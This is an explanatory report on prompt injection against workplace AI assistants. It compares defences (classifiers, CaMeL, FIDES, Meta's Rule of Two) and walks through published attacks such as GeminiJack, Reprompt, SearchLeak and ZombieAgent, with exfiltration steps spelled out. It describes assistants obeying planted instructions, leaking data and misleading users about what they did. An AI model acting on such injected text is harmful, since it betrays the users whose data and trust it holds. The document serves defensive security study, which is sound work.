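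For a program, 46 attempts is still very little work. The researchers also report getting past several filters at once. However, they gave the search more help than many attackers have, including the filter's confidence score after each attempt, and they did not attack Gemini or Copilot as complete products. A company monitoring its service might notice someone sending dozens of variations. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. An employer can reasonably expect these defences to stop copied attacks, but cannot rely on them to stop someone who has studied the product.

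### Changes in 2026

Google has since put more effort into updating its defences quickly. Gavish writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". When Google learns of a new attack, it generates variations and uses them to retrain its classifiers and improve the model. Retraining takes time, so Google can first change the rules that govern links, confirmations and the sequences of tools Gemini may use. It measures each improvement by attacking Workspace apps with and without the change. The test is sensible, but Gavish gives no success rates, and a new attacker may try something unlike the variations Google generates.

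Microsoft has moved some of its filtering to an earlier stage. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that Defender for Office 365, its email security service, would look for prompt injections in incoming mail. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that Defender treats such messages as high-confidence phishing and quarantines them, so Copilot should never retrieve them. The feature is on by default for customers with the more expensive Plan 2, and Microsoft planned a general release in early September. It is still a classifier, and a false alarm now does more harm because the employee loses the whole email, not just a mention of it in Copilot's answer.

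Google's newer measures also apply to Workspace Studio, where employees build automated sequences of tasks called flows. According to *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio* (Quinney, 2026), several classifiers check each flow. One compares the request, the context and the output, and stops the flow if outside content seems to have changed its purpose. A similar self-check let through up to 66 percent of adaptive attacks in Shi and colleagues' tests on Gemini 2.0. Quinney does not say how well the new check performs.

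Studio can also require the owner's approval before a flow sends anything outside the company. Administrators can set rules that allow the action, block it or ask the owner, depending on which data the flow has used and who will see the result. Fewer requests could reduce approval fatigue, provided the rules still catch risky actions. For example, a flow that sends a client the same harmless reminder every week could run without approval, while one that had read a confidential file would have to stop.

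## 2025: assistants designed to limit what injected text can do

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned developers against treating prompt injection as a new kind of SQL injection, because the comparison can lead them to expect an equally complete fix. Parameterised queries fix SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix, since a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

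David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C thinks the risk in a language model is permanent. Developers should therefore expect some injections to succeed and use ordinary software to restrict what the assistant can do next. If the remaining risk is still too high, the job may not suit a language model.

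The post also recommends giving a model that reads someone's text only that person's privileges, a rule of thumb from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. This is a strict form of least privilege, the principle that a program should get only the access its job requires. For example, a supplier can send an employee an invitation but cannot delete the employee's meetings, so a model reading the invitation should not be able to delete them either. Taken literally, the rule would stop a calendar assistant from working, because the assistant has to both read outsiders' events and change the calendar. Several designs avoid this problem by separating the two jobs.

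### Fixing the plan first

Suppose an employee asks, "Find a free hour with Dana tomorrow and send her an invitation." The employee's calendar contains a supplier's event with four malicious instructions in its title: delete the employee's next meeting, add the supplier as a guest to any new event, copy the day's other meeting titles into that event's description, and treat every hour before five as busy. An assistant that reads the title before deciding what to do might follow all four.

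Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe a design called plan-then-execute, in which the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside content. Here the list might be:

1. Read the employee's events for tomorrow.
2. Read Dana's events for tomorrow.
3. Create an event with Dana as the only guest, with the time and description still to be filled in.

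The software allows only these calls. The assistant cannot delete a meeting because the plan does not include deletion, and it cannot add the supplier because the plan already fixes the guest list.

However, the model fills in the time and description after it has read the malicious title. It may choose the wrong hour or copy the other meeting titles into the invitation, where Dana will see them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a similar example, in which an assistant emails the user's schedule to their boss. An injection in the calendar cannot change the recipient but can rewrite the email, which could do harm if, for example, the message asked a colleague to approve a payment.

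The guest list is safe only if Dana's address comes from a reliable source. If the assistant searched old emails for it, an outsider who had signed a message "Dana" could supply their own address.

Delayed instructions, like those in the Gemini attacks, are another problem. If the calendar text is still in the context when the employee says "thanks", the supplier's instructions may influence the model's next plan.

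### Two separated models

In April 2023 Willison proposed a stricter arrangement, the dual LLM pattern. A privileged model plans the work and can call tools but never receives untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools.

For the meeting with Dana, ordinary software fetches the two calendars and stores them in variables, which are named containers for data. The privileged model receives only the variables' names. It outputs an instruction for the quarantined model to find a free hour, and the software stores the answer in another variable. The privileged model then outputs an instruction to send an invitation for the time in that variable, and the software fills in the actual time when it sends the invitation.

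The supplier's title never reaches the model that chooses the tools, so it cannot cause a deletion. An instruction that waits for "thanks" should also fail, as long as the software keeps answers based on the calendar out of that model's later context.

The quarantined model can still follow instructions in the title. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a mathematical analysis of these designs, shows that an injection cannot add a tool call but can cause a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. In one of its examples, the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply, which the plan sends. For Dana's invitation, the software could accept only a time as the answer. This would keep the meeting titles out, but the time could still be wrong.

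### CaMeL turns the request into a program

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, adds checks on the data itself. The privileged model writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A simplified version for this task would be:

```
mine = read_calendar("me", "tomorrow")
hers = read_calendar("Dana", "tomorrow")
hour = ask_quarantined_model("Which hour is free in both?", mine, hers)
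create_event(guest=company_directory("Dana"), time=hour)
```

An interpreter, the software that runs the program, gives every value tags called capabilities. These record where the value came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). The tags on `hour` show that it depends on both calendars. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the call, its arguments and their tags to a policy, a Python function that allows or denies the call.

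One policy would accept a guest's address only if it came from the company directory or the employee's request. Another would allow text in an invitation only if every guest already had permission to read the sources of that text. The second policy would stop the assistant from sending the other meeting titles to Dana.

If the second policy also covered times, it would block the invitation the employee wanted, because the free hour depends on private events that Dana is not allowed to read. The company would need an exception for times, which would let the supplier keep some influence over the hour.

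For a task this simple, the program could compare the events' start and end times without using a model, so no wording in a title could affect the result. The supplier could still make an hour look busy by sending an invitation that covered it.

| Supplier's instruction | Fixed plan | Two models | CaMeL with suitable policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the next meeting | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
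| Add the supplier as a guest | Blocked if the plan fixes the guests | Blocked if the plan fixes the guests | Blocked by checking where the address came from |
| Copy other meeting titles into the invitation | Possible | Possible unless the answer can only be a time | Blocked if Dana may not read them |
| Choose the wrong hour | Possible | Possible | Possible |

### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL's central claim is control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as confining the assistant's tool calls to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. With policies, CaMeL also restricts the data each call may use. The guarantee holds for any wording the attacker tries because CaMeL, unlike a classifier, does not have to recognise the attack.

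CaMeL assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). If the employee pastes a malicious message into the request, or a tool's description contains an injection, the planning model reads it as trusted text. CaMeL also depends on its policies being correct.

An attacker can also exploit a program that chooses between actions. Suppose the program emails Dana to suggest next week if tomorrow is full. The supplier can trigger that email by making tomorrow look full, even though the title cannot add a new action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it on an assistant that operates a web browser. The assistant had planned to dismiss any cookie notice, so it clicked on an advertisement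 disguised as one.

The choice between branches can also reveal private information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives an example in which an injected answer selects a branch based on private notes. The branch taken discloses one bit about the notes, even if the tags prevent the text itself from leaving. Peters-Gill and colleagues report a related fault in CaMeL's interpreter, found by other researchers. The interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted when the value depends on an untrusted condition.

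### CaMeL on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the simulated environment that Nasr and colleagues used to test filters, contains 97 ordinary tasks involving office work, Slack, banking and travel. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's injection attacks with comparable task performance. However, Kolluri and colleagues report that designs such as CaMeL and FIDES, a Microsoft system, reduced task completion by up to 30 percent. The loss depends heavily on the model, which has to write a working program before seeing the data.

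Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's creators, tested newer models on a version of AgentDojo in which an orchestrator delegates the work to specialised agents, as Gemini's did when Nassi and colleagues attacked it. The team ran 949 attack cases for each model and arrangement, without any data policies. These are the proportions of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
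|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so its results provide little evidence about the design. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against the model. The results for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are more informative and also show a gap between agents.

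In a separate demonstration, the team asked an orchestrator to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained an injected instruction to email the data to an outsider. CaMeL kept this text away from the planning models of the database agent and the orchestrator. But the orchestrator's program put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. That agent wrote a program that sent the Slack message and emailed the data to the outsider.

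The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their benchmark worked this way. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. For example, the calendar assistant's orchestrator could send another agent the instruction "create an event at the supplied time", with the time in a variable that the receiving agent's planning model cannot read.

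CaMeL still reduced task completion in ordinary use. In a second benchmark, on industrial equipment maintenance, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Extending CaMeL across agents lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average. Many failures occurred because a tool's result showed that an extra step was necessary and the program did not include that step.

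These designs are harder to apply to assistants that operate a screen instead of calling named tools. Foerster and colleagues had the planning model prepare for what might appear on the screen by writing programs with about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four in AgentDojo. Their assistant achieved at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models that weren't restricted this way. Data policies are also hard to write for such an assistant, because the same click can delete a file or close a window.

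### FIDES and labels on information

Microsoft's FIDES gives the planning model more freedom than CaMeL, in which the model writes the whole program in advance. In FIDES, the model chooses one step at a time and can use some results to decide what to do next. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES allows this by using labels that travel with the data.

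An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from an untrusted source is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When FIDES combines two sources, only people who may read both can read the result. If the employee and the supplier can see one event, and the employee and Dana can see another, the label on a summary of both is

{employee, supplier} ∩ {employee, Dana} = {employee}

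FIDES applies two main policies before a tool call. The first allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it came from trusted information. The second allows data to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read it. For a particular tool, developers can require that a call satisfy both policies or accept a call that satisfies either one.

Like CaMeL, FIDES hides untrusted text in variables and can query a quarantined model about it. The planning model can open a variable, but the planning model's context then becomes untrusted, and the first policy blocks later consequential actions. The planning model can avoid this by having the quarantined model answer in a restricted form.

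Costa and colleagues describe an assistant that checks three emails for a meeting request and creates an event if it finds one. The quarantined model first answers yes or no, which gives an attacker one bit of influence over the planning model, too little to carry a new instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, and the planning model passes them to the calendar without reading them. For Dana's invitation, a choice among eight possible hours would carry three bits (2³ = 8), so an attacker could pick a bad hour but could not add a guest.

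In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against a basic assistant, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none with them on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded three successes with the policies on. Costa and colleagues' count of zero excludes cases where a policy blocked the call, where the policies allowed the action, or where an injection only altered some text without changing the tool calls or leaking secrets. An invitation with a false description could fall into the last group.

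Without attacks, the basic assistant completed 75 percent of the office tasks, compared with 59 percent for FIDES with its policies on. Across all four settings, the average fell from about 84 to 50 percent. The basic assistant with the same policies averaged 42 percent, so FIDES recovered some of the loss by hiding text in variables.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a fixed sequence of actions to work for most mail and calendar requests. The office tasks in AgentDojo support this, since Costa and colleagues judged that only 5 percent required the assistant to choose its actions based on what it read, compared with 44 percent of the banking tasks. But employees in a real office also make requests such as "do everything on this list", where the instructions the employee wants followed are in the untrusted text.

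### Meta's Rule of Two on a calendar

Developers can apply a simpler rule without writing labels or a special interpreter. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October, an assistant should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

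An assistant that needs all three should be supervised, for example by having a person approve its actions. The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its last property is broader and includes changing the calendar, so the rule also addresses attacks that delete meetings without stealing anything.

The assistant that arranges the meeting with Dana has all three properties. To remove the first, the company could hide events sent by outsiders from the assistant, but it might then schedule Dana's meeting at the same time as the supplier's. Showing the assistant only the start and end times of those events would help. Meta suggests accepting messages only from trustworthy senders, but in the calendar study the attacker could be a colleague or former partner.

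The assistant needs the second property, access to private data, to find a free hour, which leaves the third property to restrict. The assistant can propose a time and draft the invitation, and the employee can approve it.

Approval works well against an unexpected guest or a description full of meeting titles, because the employee can see both. It works less well against a wrong meeting time, because the employee used the assistant to avoid comparing the calendars. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that even a careful user could miss data hidden in invisible characters.

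Meta acknowledges that people may approve warnings without thinking, and that the rule does not cover less serious results such as false information in a reply. The rule also applies only within one session, but an injection saved to memory can return in a later one, so the later session would have to treat that memory as untrustworthy input.

### Fewer approvals, but more policies to write

Information-flow control could make approvals more useful by requiring them only for actions that the labels cannot show to be safe. Kolluri and colleagues, at Microsoft and two universities, argue that earlier comparisons overlooked this benefit. An ordinary assistant seems to complete more tasks partly because it is tested as if it could take any action without asking for approval.

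On AgentDojo with the o3-mini model, a basic assistant that asked before every consequential action would have needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed, while FIDES would have needed about 19. When nobody was available to approve actions, the basic assistant completed 24 percent of tasks and FIDES completed 50 percent.

The team's successor to FIDES, Prudentia, completed 59 percent of tasks. It gives the planning model information about the labels and policies so that the model can avoid steps that would require approval. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19 approvals, compared with 37 for FIDES, but Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73 percent against 76).

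Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each action based on it. For an email containing a ten-item to-do list, the user would answer one request instead of ten. But a careless endorsement would be dangerous, because Prudentia would then treat any malicious instruction in the email as trusted. The researchers counted approvals in sessions without attacks and assumed, without testing it, that people would reject harmful requests.

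Developers also have to label the data and write the policies. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a gateway that adds labels to existing tools. To connect a new service fully, a developer must specify the structure of each tool's results, write a function that passes labels from the tool's inputs to its outputs, and write or choose a policy. A calendar service with tools for listing, creating, moving and deleting events would need this work for each tool. Microsoft suggests using tools' existing descriptions, such as "read-only" or "destructive", as a substitute that takes less work but is less precise.

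### From research into products

Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental option in Agent Framework, its software for building AI agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an assistant that reads public bug reports and can post comments. An injected instruction may cause the model to open a file of secrets, but FIDES labels the file as private and blocks the assistant from posting its contents publicly. Developers can have the block appear as an approval request that names the tool and the label that triggered it.

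If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its results as trusted and public by default, which is the least safe assumption for a tool that reads invitations. Microsoft has asked developers whether the framework should treat unlabelled results as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but one forgotten label could then block legitimate work, because untrusted content affects the rest of the run.

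Microsoft has also built prototypes closer to office work. It added experimental support to GitHub Copilot's command-line assistant, and its gateway covers selected Work IQ tools, which connect agents to services including mail and Teams. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, it needs Alex's approval to reply to Marco. Marco hasn't injected anything, but the check is still useful because a model can also leak information by mistake.

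Google's administrator rules for Workspace Studio flows use a related idea. Microsoft's two announcements are about developer tools, so they do not show whether Microsoft 365 Copilot uses the same labels.

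## December 2025–June 2026: attacks that passed the new defences

Between December 2025 and June 2026, five companies that sell security products published demonstrations of six attacks on AI assistants already in public use. By then, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had added injection classifiers, limits on images and links, and other restrictions on what their assistants could do with outside text. Each attack either got past these measures or worked on a product that lacked them.

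The publication dates don't show when the flaws existed. SafeBreach published its attack in June 2026 but had reported it in August 2025, and Google had mitigated it by November 2025.

| Attack | Product | What the victim did | Fixed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeminiJack | Gemini Enterprise | Ran a routine search | By November 2025 | December 2025 |
| Miggo's calendar attack | Gemini with Google Calendar | Asked whether a day was free | Before publication | January 2026 |
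| Fake Context Alignment | Gemini's voice assistant on Android | Asked for notifications, then said yes | November 2025 | June 2026 |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Clicked a link | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Clicked a link | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| ZombieAgent | ChatGPT connected to services such as Gmail | Asked about email, or shared a file with ChatGPT | December 2025 | January 2026 |

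### GeminiJack: a search that retrieved the attacker's document

Gemini Enterprise is a Google platform that employees use to search their company's data. The company first chooses which sources to connect, such as Gmail, Calendar and Docs, and the platform can then draw on them for every query, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. Noma Security found that an outsider could use this search to steal data. Paganini (2025), in *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*, quotes Noma's description of the attack, which has four steps:

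1. The attacker shares a document or sends an email or invitation. It contains instructions for Gemini to search for sensitive terms, such as "acquisition", and to put the results into the address of an image on the attacker's server.
2. An employee searches for something routine, such as budget plans.
3. Gemini retrieves the attacker's item along with the company's own documents, and runs the attacker's searches as well as the employee's.
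4. Gemini's answer includes the image. The employee's browser requests it and so sends the results to the attacker.

The last step uses the same image method as EchoLeak. The third step makes GeminiJack more dangerous than EchoLeak, whose email could leak only what the victim's conversation had already brought into the context. In GeminiJack, the employee's search had to match the planted item, but the attacker chose what to steal.

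Noma called the attack "zero-click", although the employee still had to run that search. The employee did not have to open the planted item, and SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* points out that an attacker can share a document without sending a notification.

Noma reported the flaw in June 2025, the month Google described how the Gemini app blocks images from outside addresses. Gemini Enterprise evidently had no equivalent protection, since TechNadu reports that it did not filter the HTML (the code for displaying web pages) in the model's output. GeminiJack therefore exploited a second Google product that the image rule did not cover, and did not defeat the rule itself.

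According to TechNadu, the test extracted lengthy emails, but the model had to write all the stolen data into a web address, and servers commonly reject very long addresses. An attacker who wanted a whole mailbox would have needed many images or many searches. The test therefore does not fully support Paganini's claim that one injection could have taken years of emails and entire document repositories.

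Google confirmed receipt of the report in August and took until November to fix the problem, although Paganini also says that the fix was quick. Google changed how Gemini Enterprise works with its retrieval and indexing systems. It also separated the platform from Vertex AI Search, a Google Cloud product for building search tools, where Noma had found the same flaw. The claim in Noma's report that the fix addresses "the core issue of instruction/content confusion" is hard to accept, because language models still have no reliable way to separate instructions from content. Noma's Sasi Levi also told SC Media, in *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, that Google had not disclosed the technical details.

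There is no evidence that anyone used GeminiJack against a real company. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) classifies it as a hazard and found no report of actual harm in the news coverage.

### Miggo's calendar attack: private meetings copied into a new event

In January 2026 the security company Miggo described an attack on Gemini's connection to Google Calendar that required no image, link or outside server. The attacker sent the victim an invitation with instructions for Gemini in the event's description. According to CyberInsider, the instructions were to summarise all the victim's meetings on a particular day, including private ones, create a new event called "free" with the summary in its description, and tell the victim that the time slot was free.

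The payload did nothing until the victim asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether they were free on Saturday. To answer, Gemini read the day's events and their descriptions. It then created the new event, copied the private meetings into it and gave the harmless reply, which was also a sensible answer to the question. The victim could have found the summary by opening the event called "free", but they had no reason to look based on the conversation.

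#### Who could read the new event

The attacker gained nothing unless they could see the details of events on the victim's calendar. Google lets administrators choose whether employees' main calendars share nothing, only free or busy times, or all information within the organisation by default. Employees can change this default and mark individual events as private.

A colleague could read the stolen summary if the victim's calendar shared full event details with them. That colleague could already read the victim's ordinary meetings, so the attack mainly exposed meetings marked as private, which Gemini copied into an event without that protection. If the calendar shared only free and busy times, the colleague would have seen only a busy period. Someone outside the company could have read the summary only if the victim had shared full event details with them.

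Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) quotes Miggo's research head, Liad Eliyahu, as writing that the new event was visible to the attacker "in many enterprise calendar configurations". SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) says "some", and neither article gives a number. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* leaves out the condition and reports that the attacker could read the event, which makes the attack sound as useful to a stranger as to a colleague.

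#### Why the detection model missed it

Eliyahu says Google's injection classifiers missed the payload because it was "plausible as a user request". People often ask assistants to summarise a day's meetings and create events. The text contained no suspicious address, and a classifier based on wording would have had little to distinguish the attacker's request from one by the calendar's owner.

The harm depended on facts that were not in the request's wording. An outsider had written it, the meetings were private, and other people could read the new event. A classifier could in principle treat any instruction in an event description as suspicious, but descriptions often contain legitimate ones, such as a request to read the agenda and add comments. Eliyahu's account is an inference, since Miggo could not see how Google's model scored the text, but it fits earlier evidence that attackers beat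 filters by imitating office procedures.

The other defences didn't help either. Gemini's filters for images and links had nothing to remove. Google required confirmation before Gemini deleted an event but did not treat creating one as risky, so Gemini carried out this harmful action without confirmation.

Restricting who could read the data would have worked better than judging the wording. For example, CaMeL's policy for invitation text would have stopped Gemini from copying private meetings into an event that more people could see, whatever the description said. Miggo's advice includes tracking where data came from and using software that assesses intent while the assistant is running.

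Google confirmed Miggo's findings and mitigated the flaw. Miggo described a test and reported no victims.

### Fake Context Alignment: a "yes" to a question the user did not understand

Or Yair, one of the three researchers behind the 2025 calendar attacks, tested whether Google's repairs would hold. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how he attacked the Gemini voice assistant on Android phones. Gemini's Utilities agent has a tool that reads notifications aloud, so anyone who could make a notification appear on the phone could put text into Gemini's context once the victim asked Gemini for their notifications. WhatsApp, SMS and Slack all worked as entry points.

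#### False messages from real contacts

In the simplest version, Gemini called no further tools. A notification could make Gemini announce a message that nobody had sent, such as a request, supposedly from the victim's manager, to upload research documents to a certain folder. If the attacker didn't know the manager's name, the payload could direct Gemini to use the name of the first real sender in the notifications.

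Yair argues that people mostly ask for spoken notifications when they can't hold the phone, such as while driving, and so are unlikely to check the screen. This seems right, and it makes the attack more persuasive than a false calendar entry. He did not test how many people would comply.

#### How the approval failed

Yair needed Gemini to use other tools to open a window or start a Zoom call, and Google's repairs hindered this. He first tried delayed tool invocation, the method from the calendar study, with an instruction to open the window when the user said "yes" or "thanks". Gemini refused every time, though Yair does not say how many times he tried.

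Yair then varied the conversation. Gemini opened the window if the user explicitly asked it to, or if the injected text made Gemini ask whether the user wanted it opened and the user said yes. Yair concluded that a security check compared the user's answer with Gemini's last output and allowed the action if the two made sense together. The Hacker News (2026) notes that he inferred this from black-box testing, in which a researcher observes a system's behaviour without seeing its code.

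If he was right, the check had a serious weakness. It examined the text of the conversation, while the user knew only what they had heard and understood. Yair found two ways to separate these, which he named Fake Context Alignment:

- Gemini asked for permission in a language the user did not know, then asked a harmless question in English. The user took the foreign words for a glitch and answered the English question.
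- Gemini put the request for permission into the text of a link. Its voice function did not read such text aloud, so the user heard only a question about whether they were still there.

In both cases the user said yes to one question and the software counted it as an answer to the other. Yair's most reliable version combined the two methods by putting a foreign-language question inside a silent link. The voice assistant made this easier by automatically turning on the microphone after asking a question, which encouraged the user to reply.

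Unlike approval fatigue, this failure did not depend on carelessness. Even a careful listener would have said yes, because they never heard, in words they understood, what they were agreeing to.

#### What the attacker could reach

With this method, Yair again controlled household devices, opened web pages and started a Zoom call that transmitted video. He also got Gemini to save a false name for the user in its long-term memory and to create a daily task to read the user's recent messages at 8 p.m. Delayed instructions had failed to trigger either function in his earlier study. Gemini's memory belongs to the user's account, so he warns that a notification on a phone could affect Gemini on the same person's computer.

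The Zoom call also had to pass Gemini's new checks on web addresses. Gemini now refused any address that Google's Safe Browsing service listed as unsafe or did not recognise. It also seemed to refuse addresses with parameters, the extra values after a question mark, even on approved sites. Yair got around the Safe Browsing check with an approved site that redirected the phone to Zoom. In the demonstration he used SafeBreach's domain but set the test phone to connect to a local server instead of the real site. A real attacker would have needed to own or take over a site with a good reputation.

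SafeBreach did not report stealing meeting titles or email subjects, which Nassi and colleagues had done by adding them to a web address. Google's stricter handling of web addresses may have prevented this. SafeBreach says it recovered "almost all" of the earlier effects, which is fair for actions on the phone, but its evidence on data theft is much weaker.

Google told SafeBreach on 14 November 2025 that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks. The classifier screens the text of notifications. SafeBreach does not say whether Google also changed the check on the user's answer or made the voice function read link text aloud. If Google did neither, a payload that gets past the classifier could exploit the same misunderstanding.

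A more dependable design would have ordinary software, rather than the model, ask the user to confirm the action. The software would name the action in the user's chosen language, read the question aloud and accept only an answer to that question. An injected instruction could still cause the question to appear, but could not change its wording.

TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that the researchers found no evidence of real-world exploitation. The "millions" in its headline refers to people who might have been exposed.

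### Reprompt and SearchLeak: links that asked Copilot a question

Varonis attacked two of Microsoft's Copilot products without putting anything into the victim's mail, calendar or files. Many AI services let users create shortcuts by putting a question in a web address, which the service submits as soon as the page opens. If a victim clicks a link containing an attacker's question, Copilot receives the question as if the victim had typed it.

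The attacker's text arrived in the place reserved for the user, so a defence like spotlighting would have had no outside text to mark.

#### Reprompt on Copilot Personal

Varonis's *Reprompt* describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer assistant. The attack did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, which companies buy. In *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration*, Underhill (2026) repeats Varonis's statement that the attack bypasses "enterprise security controls entirely". The attack could still matter to an employer whose staff used Copilot Personal at work.

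Copilot had two safeguards against sending data to an outside server. It usually needed a reason to open a web address, and it could remove sensitive text from the address before opening it. Varonis got past the first safeguard with a puzzle that Copilot could solve only by opening the address. The second safeguard applied only to the first request, so the researchers told Copilot to do everything twice and compare the results. In one test, Copilot removed a secret phrase from the address on the first attempt but sent it on the second.

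The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions. In the demonstration, it requested in turn the victim's local time, their location, what Copilot had learned about them and a summary of their last conversation. The attacker could use each answer to choose the next question. Inspecting the original link would not have revealed these later requests. The exchange continued after the victim closed the Copilot tab.

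Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Varonis advises vendors to apply their safeguards to repeated and follow-up requests too, which would have stopped the trick of asking twice.

#### SearchLeak on Microsoft 365 Copilot

The same kind of link worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, which finds an employee's emails, meetings and files. Taler (2026) writes in *SearchLeak* that this surprised Varonis, which had expected stronger protection in the business product. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so filters that look for suspicious websites were unlikely to block it.

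In the demonstration, the question in the link made Copilot find an email and put its title into the address of an image. Two defences were meant to stop the request for that image from reaching the attacker's server.

Microsoft knew that HTML in a model's answer could make a browser load something, so Copilot wrapped the answer in a code block, which makes the browser show HTML as plain text. But Copilot added the wrapping only after the model had finished writing, while the page displayed the answer as it arrived. The browser therefore requested the image in the answer before the wrapping was in place. This is a race condition, an error in which the result depends on which of two events happens first.

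The second defence was a content security policy, which stopped the browser from requesting an image from the attacker's server but allowed requests to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's search for similar pictures downloads a picture from any address it receives. The victim's browser sent Bing the attacker's address with the email's title in it, and Bing's server then requested that address. EchoLeak had got around the same kind of policy a year earlier by using picture previews in Microsoft Teams.

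An email title alone can be valuable, since some services put login codes there. Taler lists other data that Copilot could reach with the employee's permissions, including salary information, acquisition plans and meeting notes. This wider access follows from how the product works, but the published example extracted only one title. The victim might have noticed Copilot working on a question they had not asked, but by then the data had already been taken.

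Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in early June 2026, before Varonis published it on 15 June (Daily Security Review, *CVE-2026-42824*). Customers did not have to install anything. There was no public evidence of active exploitation at that point, according to WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026).

| | Reprompt | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Data within reach | The user's details, Copilot's memory and past conversations | Company email, meetings and files that the employee may open |
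| How the data left | Copilot opened the attacker's address | The browser requested an image through Bing |
| Safeguard that failed | A check on the first web request only | Wrapping added too late, and a policy that trusted Bing |
| Further instructions from the attacker's server | Yes | None in the demonstration |

### ZombieAgent: ChatGPT, one character at a time

OpenAI's Connectors feature lets ChatGPT access workplace services such as Gmail, Outlook, Teams and Google Drive. The security company Radware had already used this access in ShadowLeak, its attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. OpenAI patched that flaw in early August 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). Under OpenAI's new rule, described in Radware's *ZombieAgent*, ChatGPT could open a web address only exactly as it had received it, with nothing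 added.

Within two months, Radware found a way around this defence that sent out stolen text without adding it to an address. The attacker's email included a list of complete addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. To send a name, ChatGPT opened the address for the name's first letter, then the one for its second, and so on, without changing any of them. The attacker's server recorded which addresses ChatGPT opened and put the text back together.

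The rule failed because the choice among fixed addresses can itself carry information. Choosing one of 37 addresses carries log₂ 37, or about 5.2 bits, enough to identify one character. The requests might arrive out of order, so Radware also made separate addresses for each position in the text. A block of b letters and digits then requires 36 × b addresses, or 360 for ten characters. This is slow compared with a single image request, but login codes and names are short, so they need few requests.

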